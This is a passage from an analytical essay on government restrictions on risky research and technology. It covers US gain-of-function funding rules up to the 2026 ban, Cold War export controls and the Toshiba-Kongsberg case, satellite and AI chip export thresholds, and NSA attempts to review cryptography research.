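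An NIH committee judged a set of coronavirus experiments "technically not covered" by the moratorium, according to emails described in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, an article from U.S. Right to Know, an advocacy group that campaigns on this subject. The plans included building a new strain with a SARS gene that helps make that virus more infectious to humans. One committee member thought this "should be OK" if only one gene was involved.

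Research can escape a restriction in this way without anyone relabelling it. Officials read an imprecise rule and decided that the experiments fell outside it, and they may have been right about the wording. Applying the rule meant predicting what an altered virus would do, and the P3CO framework excluded natural pathogens, however dangerous. A critic could reasonably reply that a rule so open to interpretation protects little, particularly when the agency interpreting it also wants to fund the research.

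The dispute over the origin of Covid-19 has made the debate over these restrictions more bitter. In its 2026 review, GAO found no source that definitively attributed an outbreak, or even an illness, to gain-of-function research of concern. Some of its sources considered a laboratory accident possible, and one of the eight experts it interviewed considered it proved beyond a reasonable doubt. GAO has also found that the origin of a pandemic is difficult to determine. The later restrictions therefore rest on a risk that most of these experts acknowledge and a disputed accident.

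### Broader categories in 2024, a suspension in 2025

In May 2024, the White House tried to close some of the gaps with a new policy that created two categories of research for special review. The first covered dual-use research and now included work with every select agent. The second covered experiments that might produce a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, whatever microbe the researchers started with. That wording would have dealt with one objection from the Wuhan dispute, because starting with a seemingly harmless microbe would no longer have exempted an experiment.

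Zimmer and Mueller (2024), in the *New York Times*, wrote that the change replaced a short list of pathogens with broad categories that also took account of threats to crops and livestock. The policy was still a compromise. *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a *Science* report carried by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, noted that it was narrower than a proposal from the year before. Supporters quoted by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health called the existing restrictions "insufficient to ensure safety and security" and expected the new policy to provide strong oversight.

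Agencies had a year to prepare for the 2024 policy, until May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump signed an executive order directing the White House science office to revise or replace it, so there is almost no evidence of how the 2024 categories would have worked. The order also called for guidance on suspending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until a new policy was ready.

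NIH acted on this in June. Its *Implementation Update* (2025) ended funding for such research in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended it elsewhere. The definition covered research on any infectious agent or toxin that could cause disease by "enhancing its pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility", as quoted in University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025). Grantees had to review their own projects and report any that met the definition. The notice went out on June 18 with a deadline of June 30, according to Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*.

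Forty projects were still on hold in the summer of 2026, more than three times the number that remained under the 2014 pause after exemptions. About half involved tuberculosis, according to a report in *Science*, available in Chinese as 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics, so scientists do not usually consider it likely to cause a dangerous outbreak. The suspension probably caught so many of these projects because the order's list of worrying outcomes includes resistance to treatment, an obvious subject for tuberculosis researchers. Some of the other suspended projects examined antibodies against deadly viruses without using the viruses directly.

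### How the 2026 ban works

The replacement policy took more than fourteen months. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bears the date July 20, and the White House released it on July 28. It prohibits federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, if the research could also have "significant negative societal consequences". In plainer words, the outcomes are:

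1. making a biological agent more harmful;
2. disrupting useful immunity to it or weakening a vaccine against it;
3. making it resist treatment or prevention, or evade detection;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. creating or rebuilding an agent that has been eradicated or become extinct.

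The policy's definition of a biological agent covers almost any microbe, infectious material or biological toxin that can harm a living thing, as well as microbes that spoil food or damage equipment. Many routine experiments might involve one of the seven outcomes, so the policy relies mainly on the test of societal consequences to separate dangerous research from ordinary research. It defines these consequences as substantial harm to public health, farming, the economy, national security or the environment. Its examples include trade losses involving an important farm product and a surge in hospital admissions that overwhelms the health system. It gives no figure for how likely the harm must be and does not define "substantial risk".

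The policy states that some research should not go ahead "in any circumstance", but a footnote instructs readers to weigh a project's possible contribution to vaccines or treatments against the possible harm. A researcher with a promising vaccine project might reasonably wonder whether the ban is absolute or depends on that comparison.

Work that *could* lead to one of the outcomes, with similar consequences, counts as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. It may receive funding after a review meant to confirm that it falls outside the ban. The policy does define this threshold. Experts must consider the outcome more than trivially likely, so a result that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count. This partly answers GAO's complaint about the P3CO framework.

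The researcher must first state in writing whether a proposal falls into either group, and an official at the institution then certifies the application. If it may, the researcher and a committee of at least five scientists at the institution analyse the risks and benefits. If the agency is considering funding the proposal, they also write a plan to keep the work from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research. A single independent body for the whole government reviews the plan, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation, but the agency makes the final decision.

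The agency must also check the answers itself, including the negative ones. The independent body may audit up to 25 percent of negative answers each year, but it is not required to audit any. Even if it audited the maximum at random, a false "no" would have about a one in four chance of being audited in a given year.

The penalties are heavy enough to make that risk matter. A violator may lose current federal funding and be ineligible for new life sciences funding for up to five years, and the government may treat a researcher's violation as the institution's own. Each award must also state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay. This wording refers to the False Claims Act, which lets the government, or private whistleblowers on its behalf, sue people who obtain its money dishonestly. Researchers tempted to cheat may therefore worry more about well-informed colleagues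 than about auditors.

Researchers can also face penalties without lying. If work unexpectedly becomes dangerous gain-of-function research, they must stop at once and notify the agency within 24 hours. Failing to recognise the change can bring the same penalties as failing to report it.

### Mirror organisms

Another footnote extends the first outcome to creating mirror organisms, which would be microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. In theory, they could threaten all life on Earth. No government had previously passed a law against such research, according to the *Science* report, and scientists disagree about whether a ban is premature.

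This part of the policy is unusually narrow. Nobody has made a mirror organism, so for now laboratories give up little by complying, which makes the rule shallow by Downs and colleagues' test. It could become deeper if the technique became practical and laboratories wanted to use it. The footnote mentions only creating whole organisms, so research on single mirror-image molecules seems to remain eligible for funding unless it meets the general definition. Because the rule governs federal funding, a privately funded laboratory could still try to make a mirror organism.

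### Private laboratories and computer models

An executive agency can attach conditions to its grants, but according to the policy, stopping this research at every American organisation would require a new law. For now, a working group is to consider further measures for private research.

The policy does use federal funding to get information about some privately funded research. A university that receives any federal life sciences funding must assess all its research in this field and report dangerous or potentially dangerous projects that other funders support. The policy strongly encourages the university to stop those projects but does not require it to. It only encourages companies with no federal funding to comply, and warns that ignoring the policy may hurt their chances of future contracts. Moving a project from an NIH grant to a private donor is therefore a legal way around the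 ban, although the government should learn of the project if it is at such a university.

Purely computational research is mostly exempt, as it was in 2014. Researchers may use federal money to design new biological agents with software, provided that no foreign country or organisation on the government's list of concern is involved. The ban applies once a proposal includes plans to physically make a design that meets the definition. The science office is to convene a group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet, but the policy gives the group no power to stop a project. The main point of control is therefore the step from a computer file to a living microbe, where screening DNA orders may also help.

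### The case for and against a broad ban

Supporters of the new policy think the earlier system trusted funders too much. At his confirmation hearing, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya promised strong and transparent oversight, and he has argued that agencies will no longer be able to judge their own work. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) presents the policy as the first explicit prohibition of such research. Bhattacharya's claim is partly true, because the new body will be separate from the funders. It must also publish an annual report on its recommendations, which should make its decisions easier to follow than those of the P3CO group. But researchers and agencies still decide which cases reach it, unless an audit finds one they missed.

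The ban also covers a new virus from the day someone discovers it, because it is defined by seven outcomes rather than by a list of microbes. Under a list, a dangerous experiment on an unlisted microbe is allowed until officials update the list.

Even people who wanted tighter control doubt the wording. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had cautiously supported the 2025 order, thinks the ways agencies might apply the new policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, believes the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. She points out that scientists do experiments because they don't know the results, so they may be unable to say beforehand whether one will break the rule. Her objection is stronger because the penalties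 can apply to people who fail to recognise what has happened.

Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology likewise worries that researchers will come to fear the consequences of doing useful work, though he sees the policy as a step towards holding other countries to American standards. In the United States, he told CIDRAP in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, he would rather fund safer facilities and better training than prohibit research that might help detect or treat disease.

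How much harm the ban does depends partly on what the research would have produced, and experts disagree about that. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed thought that gain-of-function research of concern had advanced knowledge of pathogens, though one of the seven called the advances only incremental. They split four to four on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments. One supporter cited its use in quickly growing the Covid-19 virus to test a vaccine. One sceptic said that drug developers respond to threats found in nature, and that a mutation made in a laboratory may never appear there.

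The forty suspended projects are firmer evidence of the drawbacks of restrictions than these general arguments. If half the projects a restriction stops concern a slow-spreading, treatable disease, it is stopping much research that few people had in mind when they worried about pandemics. But these projects were suspended under the 2025 order, and some may be permissible under the 2026 test of societal consequences, though this will not be clear until the review body starts deciding cases.

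### What was in force by December 2026

The policy sets three deadlines, so press reports are correct that the new system starts in mid-November, even though parts of the policy allow 180 days. Some reports count from the policy's release instead of its date, which is why *Science* gave October 26 as the deadline for the review body.

| Time allowed | From July 20 | From July 28 | What is due |
|---|---|---|---|
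| 90 days | October 18, 2026 | October 26, 2026 | The independent review body |
| 120 days | November 17, 2026 | November 25, 2026 | Agencies' guidance to institutions and the list of foreign entities of concern |
| 180 days | January 16, 2027 | January 24, 2027 | Departments' own guidance, new award terms, and institutions' committees and training |

The policy had already replaced the rules of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, but the system for applying it was incomplete. As of early December, ASPR had posted no reviews under it. ASPR planned to run the review body through a federally funded research centre and said details would follow, but the deadline for setting up the body had already passed under either way of counting it. Universities had until January to form their committees, and agencies had until then to write the penalties into their awards.

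NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps suspended projects on hold until the new system is working, so for these projects the delay matters more than the wording of the ban. Until a review body is operating, research that the policy would allow after review has to wait alongside research it prohibits. By early December 2026, NIH's suspension had lasted almost a year and a half, longer than the year officials had planned for the 2014 pause.

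## Export licences for listed goods: machine tools, satellites, computers and chips

Unlike a funding ban, an export licence requirement also binds companies that pay for their own research, because a government can stop any firm under its jurisdiction from shipping a product abroad. The firm can still make the product and sell it at home. Most export control systems rely on lists that describe goods by technical features, such as the speed of a computer or the number of axes along which a machine tool can move.

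An American exporter first finds the entry on the control list that matches its product. That entry, the destination and the buyer together determine whether the company needs a licence. To apply for one, it describes the goods, the customer and the intended use to the Commerce Department (or to the State Department for munitions), and officials approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. They may later conduct an end-use check, visiting the customer to see whether the goods are where they should be. Companies that lie or ship without permission risk fines, prosecution of their staff and an order barring them from trading in American goods.

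These steps can take a lot of work. The National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, part of a 1987 review, describes more than 570 pages of regulations that confused even engineers, because the terms often differed from those used in industry. In early 1986 the Commerce Department reported an average wait of 27 days for a decision, while exporters, who counted from mailing the application to receiving the answer, reported 54. One company waited 910 days for permission to sell a $450,000 spectrometer to a medical institute in Eastern Europe. The instrument needed a licence because it contained microprocessors and disk drives that factories in several countries were making by the million. Meanwhile, a German competitor sold several similar instruments to the Soviet bloc.

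### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

A licence requirement achieves little when a foreign competitor can make the same sale. In 1949 the United States and its allies therefore set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep militarily useful goods from communist countries. CoCom was not based on a treaty. Its members agreed on common lists and enforced them under their own laws, and any member could veto an addition. By 1987 it had sixteen members, according to a government statement in the Reagan Library (1987).

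At first Washington could pressure the other CoCom members. A 1951 law allowed it to withhold Marshall Plan aid from countries that broke the embargo, and the Korean War had persuaded most members that the danger was real. After the armistice the Europeans wanted to trade again. Gallagher and colleagues report that CoCom shortened its list in 1954, 1957 and 1958, while the United States left its own list largely unchanged. By 1987 the United States controlled 27 categories of dual-use goods that CoCom did not. It also required foreign firms to get American permission before reselling American goods, but many apparently didn't, since unrelated foreign companies submitted only about 10 percent of the applications.

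CoCom dissolved in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 with Russia as a member. Members agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods (including, for many years, encryption software) and exchange information about sales, but they cannot veto one another's exports. Elwell (2000) notes in *Export Controls* that this looser structure lets national controls differ much more than they did under CoCom. Changes to the lists still need every member's agreement, so a country that other members want to restrict can keep the lists out of date. Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has blocked updates.

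### The Bucy report's case for guarding know-how

A Pentagon advisory panel led by J. Fred Bucy, an executive at Texas Instruments, studied airframes, jet engines, scientific instruments and semiconductor devices. In the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), it argued that officials were watching the wrong things, because a country gained most by learning how to design and manufacture a product. Buying the finished product taught it much less, since engineers who took one apart could rarely work out how the factory had made it.

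The panel ranked seventeen ways of passing on technology. Building a complete factory for the buyer came at the top, along with joint ventures and licences that included extensive teaching. Ordinary product sales came near the bottom, just above brochures and trade exhibits. The panel wanted controls to concentrate on detailed know-how, products sold with sophisticated technical instruction, and "keystone" equipment, meaning the one specialised machine that completes a production line of otherwise general-purpose machines. It said the government should still restrict products with direct military uses but could approve most other sales quickly. The Commerce Department was receiving more than 200 licence applications a day, and only 20 to 25 of them concerned communist countries.

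The panel did not expect controls to preserve a lead for ever. If two countries were both improving a technology by small steps, the one behind would catch up anyway, so refusing an export was worthwhile only while it preserved a meaningful delay. The panel said the United States should refuse to export any key element of a breakthrough it had made. It also did not trust buyers' promises to use know-how peacefully, because the seller could not take the knowledge back.

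Many of the panel's members worked for companies that would have gained from freer product sales, but they also recommended tighter limits on joint ventures and technical licences, which were profitable too. A more serious objection is that limits on know-how are hard to enforce. Customs officers can inspect goods, but people can pass on know-how in conversation, and the panel itself admitted that violations by American consultants abroad would be hard to discover. Some CoCom governments also had no legal power to restrict technical data.

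Congress took up the idea in 1979 and had the Defense Department compile a list of militarily critical technologies. By 1987 the full version was a classified 800-page document. The National Academies found that it set no priorities and took little account of whether other countries already had the technology. According to Gallagher and colleagues, agencies had added whatever new technologies they thought might have military benefits, and the new controls were added to the old ones. Agencies bear little of the burden when they add an entry to such a list, which may be why a plan to guard a few technologies ended up restricting more.

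### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sales

The best-known breach of CoCom's rules involved what Bucy would have called keystone equipment. In the early 1980s a Soviet trade organisation linked to the KGB wanted computer-controlled milling machines that could make large, very smooth propellers, which make submarines quieter. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes how the organisation contacted Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, through a small trading firm. CoCom prohibited selling the Soviet Union machine tools with three or more independent axes. Toshiba Machine sold it four nine-axis machines for $17.4 million and later four five-axis machines for $10.7 million. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian manufacturer, supplied computer controls and software.

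Both companies got permission after describing the equipment as a less capable model. The list was clear about machines like these, but the officials relied on the exporters to say what was in the shipment.

The machines had been running in Leningrad for some time before anyone acted. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA officer's account, says that American officials raised the matter with Japan in 1986 and that Japan denied the violation, at one point relying on information from Toshiba. Norway began a serious investigation in early 1987, and Japan admitted the violation that summer. It isn't certain how the Americans found out. In one version, an employee of the trading firm informed CoCom after trying to blackmail his colleagues. In another, the Pentagon noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter.

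The criminal penalties were small. The court fined Toshiba Machine about $15,700, less than a thousandth of the price of the first four machines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. Two executives received suspended prison sentences. Prosecutors could charge them only over later deliveries of parts and software, because the three-year time limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had expired. Japan imposed a heavier administrative penalty, barring Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year at an estimated cost of over $100 million. The US Congress imposed its own sanctions in 1988. Japan also raised both the time limit for prosecution and the maximum prison sentence to five years.

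Estimates of the damage to the US Navy run from $1 billion to $100 billion, too wide a range to be useful. American officials gave conflicting accounts of whether Soviet propellers became quieter before or after the sale. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* reported the company's claim that the Soviets already had French equipment. Toshiba had an obvious interest in saying so, but Norwegian police also found that a Kongsberg subsidiary had sold the Soviet Union 140 computerised milling devices through other countries between 1974 and 1984, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*. If so, the Toshiba machines may have done less harm than critics said, but only because exporters had already been evading CoCom's controls for a decade.

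According to Soviet documents obtained by French intelligence, about 70 percent of the Western items the Soviets sought and obtained were under some form of control. But the Soviets met only about a third of their requirements each year, and American intelligence believed they paid at least twice the market price for illegal purchases. CoCom seems to have fitted the pattern of other export denials, which delayed determined states more often than they stopped them.

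### The 1987 estimate of what licensing cost

The National Academies review included an estimate by a consultant, Finan, that the controls had cost the American economy $9.3 billion in 1985. His *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls* started with scientific instruments, because the government had changed the rules for them twice in a year. When it relaxed licensing in April 1984, exports rose to about 7 percent above the level he would otherwise have expected. After it restored the controls at the end of the year, exports fell to 12 percent below the expected level.

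From this Finan assumed a loss of 10 percent on individually licensed exports to CoCom countries, and somewhat more on those to other Western destinations, where he judged the effects to be worse. He assumed half that rate for bulk licences, which cover many shipments, and a tenth of it for related goods that companies could ship without prior approval. The estimated losses were $3.8 billion for individual licences, $1.5 billion for bulk licences and $0.6 billion for the related goods, or $5.9 billion in all.

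Finan also estimated lost sales to the Soviet bloc. Western Europe and Japan had sold the bloc about $14.4 billion of manufactured goods that needed no individual licence. He assumed that American firms could have won a tenth of this business if their government's rules had matched its allies', which added $1.4 billion to his total. Paperwork, reduced research spending, refused licences and lost profits made up the rest, at about $0.5 billion each.

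Finan's figure is the cost of being stricter than one's allies, not the cost of export controls as such, because he compared the existing system with one in which every CoCom country applied the same rules. He thought the figure was too low, because it left out small firms that never tried to export and customers who might turn away later. But he applied a result from one industry to all the others, and some of his rates were guesses informed by interviews. He also added lost sales to the profits and research spending that those sales would have paid for, which counts some of the money twice. The panel published his figure but did not base its recommendations on it.

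Elwell points out that lost sales also overstate the loss to a country as a whole, because the workers and factories can make something else, if less efficiently. Using studies of other trade restrictions, he estimated the national loss at 5 to 35 percent of the lost exports. Applied to Finan's estimate of $7.3 billion in lost exports, that range gives a national loss of about $0.4 billion to $2.6 billion.

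The benefits were no easier to measure. A Pentagon study estimated that refusing 79 licences had denied the Soviets savings of $0.5 billion to $1 billion a year, but it didn't check whether the Soviets could have bought the technology elsewhere. The two reports are more convincing about where the burden fell. Finan found that about 94 percent of licensed trade was in goods below the highest level of military sensitivity, and an American customs officer posted abroad told the panel, "We spend most of our time chasing after PCs." The gains from control were probably concentrated in the most sensitive goods, yet officials did not examine applications for those goods any more closely.

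### Satellites on the munitions list

The United States treated commercial satellites as munitions for most of the period after 1976, but in 1996 it moved them to the Commerce Department's more lenient dual-use list. Around the same time, Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites failed. Two manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, helped the Chinese investigate the failures without US government permission, and critics feared that their advice would also improve Chinese missiles. Congress responded with a law that put all satellites and their parts back on the munitions list from March 1999.

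The law did not fit the offence well. According to *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020), the violations mainly concerned information about the rockets, which the companies' satellite licences had never covered. Congress could have improved the supervision of technical discussions at launches, but it instead restricted exports of an entire class of products, including sales to allies that had nothing to do with China.

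Satellite orders soon shifted from American to European firms. Californian firms, which then dominated the industry, announced 13 orders for the most popular type of satellite in 2000, down from 16 in 1998, while European firms' orders rose from 6 to 16, according to an industry study described in the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*. In 2003 the operator Arabsat ordered two satellites from the European firm Astrium instead of its usual American supplier, mainly because it feared export restrictions, according to The Space Review. European companies also began to advertise "ITAR-free" satellites, named after the American munitions rules, that customers could launch on cheap Chinese rockets.

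The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, put the loss at $20.8 billion between 1999 and 2009, or about $2 billion a year, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *AIA*. In a survey led by the Air Force Research Laboratory, companies attributed $2.35 billion of lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006 to licensing problems, or only about $0.6 billion a year. The association's report also gave a loss of about 9,000 direct jobs a year, according to SatNews, but SpacePolicyOnline gives 27,893, presumably because that number includes jobs at suppliers.

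Hoffner thinks the losses were overstated. The American share of satellite manufacturing fell from 63 percent in 1996–1998 to 41 percent in 2002–2005, but recovered to 69 percent by 2013, when the munitions rules still applied. In the meantime, the telecommunications bust had hurt American firms. Industry statistics also record revenue at launch, often three or more years after the order, so much of the high share before 1999 came from satellites sold under the earlier munitions rules. The State Department had likewise blamed the losses on foreign competition and technical faults in American satellites.

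Some of this is persuasive, particularly the recovery. But the same delay means that the low share in 2002 to 2005 partly reflects orders placed soon after the law changed, when the controls were likely to do the most harm. The Californian figures count orders, so the delay doesn't affect them, but they come from an interested party and cover very few satellites. The controls probably took a good deal of business from American firms for several years but did not drive them permanently from the market.

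The manufacturer of the "ITAR-free" satellites had dropped the range by 2013, and the State Department found that the range's most successful model contained American parts for which the suppliers had never obtained licences.

In a law signed in January 2013, Congress allowed the government to loosen the rules (Federal Register, 2014). New regulations returned most commercial satellites to the dual-use list in 2014. Spacecraft that carry people stayed on the munitions list, according to Foust's *Export control reform (almost) reaches the finish line*. The government also kept the prohibition that had mattered most to Congress, so no American satellite or component could go to China, even inside a foreign product. After fifteen years, the government was still restricting exports to the destination it feared, but no longer controlled the broad category of goods as tightly.

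### How quickly a fixed threshold ages

Ordinary products eventually reach an export limit based on speed, whereas a satellite remains a satellite however much the technology improves. In the 1990s the United States measured computer speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. From 1996 it required licences for civilian sales of computers above 7,000 MTOPS to a group of countries that included China, Russia and India. It had to raise the limit to 12,300 in 1999, 28,000 in 2000, 85,000 in 2001 and 190,000 in 2002, about 27 times the 1996 level. In 2006 the government replaced the measure.

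The rate of ageing is easy to work out. Suppose ordinary products have performance *P* today and double every *T* years, so that after *t* years they reach *P* × 2^(*t*/*T*). A threshold set *k* times above them stands at *kP*. The two are equal when 2^(*t*/*T*) = *k*, which gives

*t* = *T* × log₂(*k*).

If performance doubles every 1.5 years and the threshold starts at ten times the performance of ordinary products, those products reach it in about five years (1.5 × 3.32). A threshold set at a hundred times their performance lasts only about ten years. Each doubling of the initial margin adds only one doubling period, *T*, so setting a generous limit does not give regulators much more time.

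They also need to act before ordinary performance reaches the threshold. In the same example, keeping the threshold at least twice as high as ordinary performance would mean revising it after about three and a half years. Revisions can also take time to come into force. In 1997 Congress required sellers to give advance notice of exports above 2,000 MTOPS to the same group of countries, and made the president wait 180 days before a higher figure could take effect. If performance doubles every eighteen months, it rises by about a quarter in 180 days.

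As a threshold ages, it covers more and more products that buyers can get elsewhere, so exporters need more licences and each one brings less benefit. Buyers may also be able to link many permitted computers together, in which case the speed of a single machine is a poor guide to what the customer can do.

### AI chips, 2022 to early 2026

In October 2022 the Commerce Department applied performance thresholds to chips used to train and run AI models. It scored each chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processed. A chip needed a licence for export to China if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 narrowly met both thresholds. The same rules restricted equipment for making advanced chips, and Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of that equipment,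 adopted their own controls in 2023.

Nvidia quickly designed legal versions for China that calculated just as fast but exchanged data more slowly. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, one of these versions. A year after the first rule, the Commerce Department dropped the data-exchange test and added one for performance relative to a chip's size, to stop companies from avoiding the limit by combining smaller chips.

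| Date | What the US government did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences to send advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
| October 2023 | Closed the gap in the chip thresholds and extended licensing to many more countries |
| December 2024 | Added high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and put 140 more organisations on its restricted list |
| January 2025 | Announced worldwide licensing, with quotas for most countries and controls on some AI models |
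| April 2025 | Required licences for Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for China under the 2023 rule |
| May 2025 | Withdrew the worldwide scheme before companies had to comply |
| July and August 2025 | Agreed to license the H20 again, in return for 15 percent of the revenue |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Agreed to consider sales of the much faster H200 case by case, with volume limits, testing and a 25 percent payment |

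The 4,800 threshold soon became outdated. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, exceeded it, and the company made a slightly slower version for China after the 2023 change. Nvidia's best AI chip in 2024 scored about seven times as high as the A100 had in 2020, so the top score doubled roughly every seventeen months.

A fixed performance limit is not necessarily a fault in the chip controls. The Cold War computer limits became pointless once a restricted buyer could get the same performance elsewhere. But if China cannot make or buy better chips, a fixed limit leaves it further behind the leading American products every year. The government deliberately gave up part of that advantage with its decision on the H200, which scores more than three times the 2023 threshold and six to seven times as high as the H20.

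Nobody knows how many chips reach China illegally. The Center for a New American Security, a research group in Washington, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because it rests on news reports, online offers and assumptions about how much smuggling goes undetected. The *Financial Times* later estimated that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had entered China in three months of 2025. As in the Toshiba case, sellers could misdescribe the goods or send them through companies in other countries. Chinese firms could also rent chips in foreign data centres, often legally.

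Prosecutors have brought some large cases, but these are small compared with the estimated scale of smuggling. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. If an advanced chip costs about $25,000, the middle estimate of chips smuggled in 2024 alone would be worth about $3.5 billion. Inspections were even more limited. The Center for a New American Security reported that the Commerce Department had one export control officer to cover Southeast Asia and Australia, through which many of the suspected shipments passed.

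### Time bought and substitutes encouraged

Supporters of the chip controls can point to a shortage of chips in China. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would make no more than 200,000 of them that year. He was defending his own policy, but DeepSeek's founder, who had no reason to promote it, had also said that the ban on chips was a bigger problem for his company than money. Epoch AI, a research group, found in May 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it had identified, and China about 15 percent. But Epoch had found only a fraction of the world's clusters, and China already had less computing power than the United States before the controls began.

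Critics reply that the restrictions gave Chinese firms a protected market. Before the restrictions, Huawei's customers had little reason to give up Nvidia's chips and accompanying software. In 2025 Huawei introduced a system that linked 384 of its own chips and outperformed Nvidia's comparable system, though it used about four times as much electricity. The Chinese government began discouraging companies from buying even the Nvidia chips that Washington allowed. Gallagher and colleagues describe an earlier case in which China invested heavily in its own satellites after the Reagan administration refused to help it make them.

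China had announced plans to make its own advanced chips well before 2022, so the controls did not cause all of this, though they seem to have given private companies a stronger reason to cooperate with those plans. The restrictions on chipmaking equipment, however, make it harder for Huawei's suppliers to produce the substitutes in quantity.

Bucy's panel would probably have approved of restricting chipmaking equipment. People who favour selling Nvidia's chips to China similarly argue for guarding the means of production while keeping Chinese customers dependent on an American product. But the panel also wanted officials to judge each product by what a buyer could do with it. Owning a jet engine teaches a buyer little about how to make one, whereas a buyer of AI chips can immediately use them to train a powerful model, which may be the capability the controls are meant to delay.

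## Controls on cryptographic research and software

Cryptography turns messages into code that only someone with the right key can read. Banks protect payments with the same methods that armies use to protect orders. Diffie and Landau (2000) write in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that a system good enough for a billion-dollar transfer is indistinguishable from one good enough for a top-secret message. Both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company with an interest in looser rules, but officials never found a good way to separate the two uses either. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States and protects American ones, therefore had reason to worry about strong encryption no matter who sold it.

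Encryption is also much harder to contain than machine tools or the manufacturing know-how that Bucy's panel wanted to guard. A competent programmer can turn a published encryption method into a working program without a special factory or scarce materials, and anyone can then copy the program at almost no expense.

### Reviewing research before publication

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, then at Stanford, published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. Ronald Rivest and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) soon devised a practical version called RSA. Its security depends on the difficulty of factoring the product of two large prime numbers. When *Scientific American* described RSA in August 1977, 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report, according to Corrigan-Gibbs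 (2014).

That July an engineer named Joseph Meyer had written to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was about to hold a conference on the subject. He warned that publishing such work might violate arms export rules. Stanford's lawyer thought that publication was legal, but Hellman recalls him adding that the university couldn't go to jail for him if a court disagreed. The university could more easily defend a professor, so Hellman presented his two students' papers himself while they stood beside him on the stage. Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* reports that Rivest, at MIT, followed legal advice to stop mailing out his paper but later resumed. The government did not prosecute anyone.

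Meyer gave only his home address in his letter, but reporters discovered that he worked for the NSA. Vermeer treats the letter as the agency's own. However, Wallerstein (1982) notes in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that a Senate committee found Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

Official attempts at secrecy did little better. The Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, to keep an encryption device secret or face a fine and two years in prison. It withdrew the order within months, after protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then sought a law restricting cryptographic research, but Congress was not interested. Controlling grants was difficult too, because reviewers had to recognise a dangerous result before anyone had produced it. The NSA had reviewed and approved the grant that Rivest used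 to develop RSA. According to an internal history, his proposal was "so general that the Agency did not spot the threat".

The NSA turned to persuasion. A study group of academics, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel rejected compulsory review. In 1981 it recommended a trial in which authors would voluntarily send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. Authors who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five. The NSA's director would choose two members and the president's science adviser would choose three. Authors would remain free to publish even if the committee sided with the NSA. Davida, a member of the study group, dissented because he feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review.

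By 1982 the NSA had examined about 46 papers and found security problems in two, according to Wallerstein. Landau gives a total of 35, two of which needed minor changes. The authors and the agency resolved both cases. The field was producing fewer than 100 papers a year, so the reviewers probably saw a good part of them. But the small number of objections could mean the arrangement wasn't restricting much. The NSA still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through.

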